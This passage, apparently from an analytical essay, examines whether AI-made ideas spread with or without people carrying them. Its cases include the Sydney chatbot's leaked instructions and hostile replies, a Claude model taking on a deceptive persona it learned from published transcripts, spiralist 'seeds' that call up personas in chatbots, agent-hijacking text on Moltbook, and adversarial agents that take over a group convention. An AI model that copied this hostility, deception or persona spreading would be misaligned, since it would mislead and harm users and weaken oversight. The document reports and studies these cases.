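| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological feed | The people writing on X | 0.12 standard deviations when switched on, no clear effect when switched off |

Ranking can change opinions even when the material it ranks is not machine-made. Machine-made material can also change what people say, think and do without a ranked feed, so the strongest version of the sceptics' case, that production matters only through selection, is wrong about conversation and writing. It may still be right about recorded songs, which none of these studies tested.

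The figures don't show which influence is larger, because the studies measured different things at different times. Half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 is an eighth of the range, while 2.1 degrees out of 100 is about a fiftieth. But the writing experiments measured people's views on an issue they had just written about, while Piccardi and colleagues measured a long-standing feeling about millions of fellow citizens the day after the experiment ended. Someone who wrote about the death penalty may well have returned to their earlier view within days.

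"Delve" is the hardest case to attribute to production or selection alone. A podcaster may have learned it from ChatGPT, from a post that ChatGPT wrote and a recommender promoted, or from another podcaster. Ranked feeds can't explain why this word spread when it did, because they had existed for years and could promote "delve" only after people started writing it more often. But they may explain much of how far it spread. The 44% figure combines all the routes, and an algorithm that happened to favour polished, professional-sounding posts could have turned a small effect of chatting with ChatGPT into a large one.

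Studying such changes can also alter them. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* argues that AI has made it easier to measure a culture's current state but harder to predict its future, because the same technology is now part of the culture. Something similar happened on a small scale with "delve". Researchers counted its use, journalists reported the counts, and speakers then had a reason to avoid the word.

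A chatbot company could separate the routes better than any outside researcher. It could have its model say "sofa" to users in half of a country's regions and "couch" to the rest, then count both words on local radio. Posts that circulate nationally would carry both words everywhere, so a difference between the regions would come mainly from conversations with the chatbot and from neighbours repeating what they had picked up. Neither word sounds like AI, so ridicule would be unlikely to distort the result.

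## Can ideas spread among machines without human carriers?

People still had to say the word "delve" for it to spread from ChatGPT to podcasts. Kulveit and colleagues predict that ideologies could outlast their believers, which would require ideas to pass from machine to machine. Adorno and the critics of the attention economy had little reason to consider this possibility.

Machines will need some human help for a long time, if only to pay for the electricity. That doesn't count against the prediction, because a technician keeps a server running regardless of which ideas are on it. An idea depends on human carriers if people have to start it, choose to repeat it or keep it going because they like it. The old limit on harm disappears only if the idea also keeps spreading among machines after it has hurt the people it reaches.

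### Sydney

Microsoft opened a preview of its Bing chatbot on 7 February 2023. Within two days, users had got it to reveal its hidden instructions, which included its internal code name, Sydney. In long conversations its replies could become passionate or hostile. It told the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and insisted that he should leave his wife for it. Bing could search the web, so what people wrote about Sydney could affect its replies immediately. Marvin von Hagen, a user, posted the hidden instructions on Twitter. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it found his post and called him a threat.

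About ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and made the software end any conversation in which the user asked about its feelings. By then the transcripts had spread through newspapers, social media and blog posts such as *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, which collected striking examples.

In August 2024 the Twitter user xlr8harder got Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to write a rant about Roose in Sydney's style. This was the base model, which had not been trained to behave as a helpful assistant. *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* argues that Sydney had become "immortal", because later models could learn from every article, post and screenshot describing it. The essay predicted that Sydney would be stronger in Meta's next models because they would also learn from images, and many of the original conversations survived as screenshots.

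Milička and Bednářová (2026), in *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans*, had 12 models from five companies write 4,536 fables about pairs of animals. Each model wrote with the original Bing instructions, with only the sentence "You are Sydney", or with no instructions. Newer models could write as Sydney from that one sentence. A fable by one of Anthropic's Claude models had the strings of nearly identical phrases typical of the original Sydney. Milička and Bednářová think a technical fault probably caused this repetition in Bing, and the newer models don't have the fault. But they did not measure how closely the new Sydneys resembled the old one.

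Models trained on the web unsurprisingly know about Sydney, but it is less certain where they get the volatile personality. A comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* suggested that Bing ran on an early GPT-4 prepared in a hurry, without the training on human feedback that made ChatGPT polite. If so, other models with little of that training might behave similarly even if their training data never mentioned Sydney.

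To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the Sydney texts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of experiment for writing about AI in general. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment score, a measure of bad behaviour, from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about badly behaved AI increased it. Later training weakened both effects but did not remove them.

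Anthropic discovered by accident that an early version of its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes adopted the persona of a deceptive AI, probably because its training data included transcripts the company had published from an experiment on that AI. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this account from Anthropic's report on the model. Anthropic mostly trained the behaviour out and began adding markers to its transcripts so that developers could exclude them from future training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 still invented details from the same experiment.

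So a persona can pass from one model to a later one through published text. In Sydney's case, people provoked the outbursts, picked the strangest ones, published them and typed the prompts that brought the persona back. Only the copying of web pages into training data happened without much regard for their content. Sahoo therefore goes too far in describing Sydney as "propagated not by humans but by the AI training loop itself". Sahoo also credits the discovery of Sydney in other companies' models to the 2023 blog post, but that post was about Bing.

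Kulveit and colleagues suggest more cautiously that Sydney lasted because it is easy for machines to represent and reproduce. But a model can also write as Sherlock Holmes when told that it is Holmes, and this does not show that Holmes spreads among machines. Their suggestion would need evidence that models reproduce Sydney more readily than other characters with as much press coverage. Companies also usually adjust their public models to prevent Sydney-like behaviour, so selection by people has worked against Sydney.

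### Spiralism

People shared Sydney's transcripts mostly because they found them funny or alarming, but followers of spiralism shared chatbot texts because they believed them. Spiralism is a loose set of mystical beliefs that some chatbot users, especially those using OpenAI's GPT-4o, developed in 2025. Common themes in the texts are spirals, recursion and the awakening of a conscious being inside the machine.

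Adele Lopez looked through hundreds of Reddit accounts for the 2025 essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* and described how such texts travelled. Users posted "seeds", prompts meant to bring out the same kind of persona in another person's chatbot. They published manifestos their chatbots had written, and some copied messages between chatbots so the two could converse. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users, not only spiralists, protested, and the company restored the older model for paying customers within days.

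This resembles a parasite more than Sydney did, since the texts persuaded people to spend time spreading more of them. The models also partly selected the texts. A seed that failed to bring out the persona was not worth reposting, so the seeds that lasted had to work on a machine as well as appeal to a person.

A sceptic can reply that people carried these ideas, as members of small religious movements always have. Somebody had to find each text meaningful and paste it into a post or another chatbot. Followers who became ill, bored or embarrassed would stop, so the ideas still depended on their condition. Similarities between texts from people who had never met are also weaker evidence of spread than they seem, because those people were using the same model. GPT-4o could have produced text about spirals for each of them separately, much as the image loops repeatedly produced lighthouses.

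How much harm spiralism did is unclear. Lopez thought many cases were fairly benign but judged most of them parasitic. These were one reader's impressions of public posts, without a comparison group. People already in distress may also have been more likely to become involved.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. An agent here is a language model connected to software that lets it read, post and remember. People could watch but were not supposed to post. Within days, agents had posted about being conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete.

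The home page later listed more than 2.8 million agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). Far fewer people ran them. The security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts operating 1.5 million agents. *MoltGraph* (2026) links a single X account to 2,328 agents, while no other account in its data had more than four. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares the agents to programmable personas, because their owners write files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules.

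Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that posted by themselves from those that people had prompted. The usual software wakes an agent every four hours or more to check the forum, so an agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

A score below 0.5 counted as autonomous and a score above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Another 46,094 agents had posted too little to classify.

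These percentages are less reliable than they look. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and, without human interference, posts with probability p each time. Its score is then √(1 − p), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts more than three-quarters of the times it wakes. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents acted at irregular intervals, yet many of them typically acted more than once a minute, which suggests software rather than a person typing. An owner can also schedule advertisements at regular intervals, which would make human-directed posts look autonomous.

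Li checked the method mainly against a shutdown that followed a security breach at the end of January. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the times in the paper add up to about 68. If the calculation included a 68-hour gap, an agent that otherwise posted every four hours for five days would score about 1.9 and look human-influenced. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents posting in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, and concludes that human-run agents returned first. Elsewhere, Li says that the regular agents returned first because they needed no manual reconfiguration, but also that the restart reset every agent's login. If so, a person had reconnected each agent that came back.

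Li also traced six themes that had made headlines to the first agent to post about each.

| Theme | Posting pattern of the first agent | Fall in share of posts after the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Machine consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| "My human" (agents discussing their owners) | Not classified; the forum's own instructions suggested it | 3.9-fold |
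| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.6-fold |

None of the themes began with a clearly autonomous agent. But only four of the first posters could be classified, and if 15.3% of agents were autonomous, four chosen at random would include none about half the time. Li takes the themes' decline as a sign that they needed human effort to survive. But "my human" also fell almost fourfold, even though it came from the forum's instructions. The novelty may also have worn off.

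The evidence from replies is stronger. Almost 94% of comments responded to a post rather than to another comment, and only about 1% of the links between agents went both ways. On average, 91% of the material on the six themes appeared in new posts. If Crustafarianism had spread through conversation, more of it should have appeared in replies. An agent could have read one post about the religion and written another, but Li's keyword counts can't distinguish this from several owners having the same joke in mind.

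*Behind the Prompt* (2026) argues that no outside observer can tell whether an agent wrote an ordinary post on its own, because its owner could have privately instructed it to write the same thing. Large groups of agents may still differ in measurable ways. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research finding that agents shifted towards the kind of material that received upvotes, and from their assigned roles towards habits from their training data. This is the best sign on Moltbook that machines select what other machines write, although the owners had supplied the roles and could reset them at any time.

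### Agreeing on a letter

A laboratory game removes the uncertainty about who is posting, because every player is a language model. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes an experiment with groups, usually of 24, made up of copies of one model. The software repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each chose a "name" from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if they chose the same letter and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could see its last five games, but its instructions did not mention that it belonged to a group.

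Matches were rare at first, and then one letter took over. With three of the four models tested, the group agreed within 15 rounds. Groups of 200 and groups choosing from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

Some letters won more often than others. Given the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred. But groups could also develop a preference that their members did not start with. Choosing between only Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first game, which was not statistically different from a coin toss. By the third game they picked it 56.3% of the time. An agent that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while one that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Testing agents one at a time, before they had played any games, would not have revealed this bias.

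Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose the losing letter. In one case, a single agent among 48 (2%) was enough to convert the rest, while in another it took 67% of the group. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter even when no such agents were added. On a real network, someone who owned enough agents could impose a convention the same way.

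The researchers set the rules and rewarded agreement, but no person chose the winning letter or carried it between agents. Machines can therefore pass on and select a convention by themselves. But the agents could choose only from a fixed list, so nothing new could appear, and it did not matter to anyone whether Q or M won.

### What a harmful case would look like

No case so far shows an idea lasting among machines while harming the people it reaches. Harm is most plausible in spiralism, but people carried it. No harm appeared in the letter game, which had no human carriers. Even proof that spiralism badly damaged its followers would not confirm the prediction, because people have kept harmful cults going for centuries without machines. Confirming it would take an idea so harmful that it would have died out if only people had carried it.

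A simple model shows what to look for. Suppose that each agent holding an idea passes it to b other agents a week. Each week a share f of these agents lose the idea from memory, and owners disconnect a share d. While few agents hold the idea, it spreads if:

b / (f + d) > 1

If b is 0.5, f is 0.2 and d is 0.1, the ratio is about 1.7 and the idea spreads. If the idea starts costing owners money and they disconnect 40% of the affected agents each week, d rises to 0.4, the ratio falls to about 0.8 and the idea dies out. The owners' welfare therefore limits how harmful the idea can become, even if they never believe or repeat it. That limit disappears only if d stays low as the harm grows, which could happen if owners don't notice the damage or can't trace it to their agents, or if the damage falls on people who own no agents.

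On Moltbook, agents dropped out quickly without any such harm. Li classed 629 agents as autonomous in the first part of the study, and 474 of them posted nothing in the second. An idea held only by those 629 agents would have lost about three-quarters of its hosts within two weeks.

A harmful case might begin with a post that leads other agents to store it in memory and repost it. Similar material already exists. Li cites an analysis that found text designed to hijack agents in 2.6% of Moltbook's content. To confirm such a case, investigators would need records showing that agents had copied the post over several generations, with changes along the way, without any owner asking them to. They would also have to show that the successful versions cost people money or gave them dangerous advice, and kept spreading after the victims had disconnected their agents.

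Researchers could test this on a closed network, with volunteers who each own a few agents and have a small budget. They would publish two versions of the same post, one that costs owners nothing and one that makes agents spend the budget on reposting it. The volunteers could disconnect their agents at any time. If the expensive version lasted as long as the free one, the owners' losses would no longer be limiting its spread.
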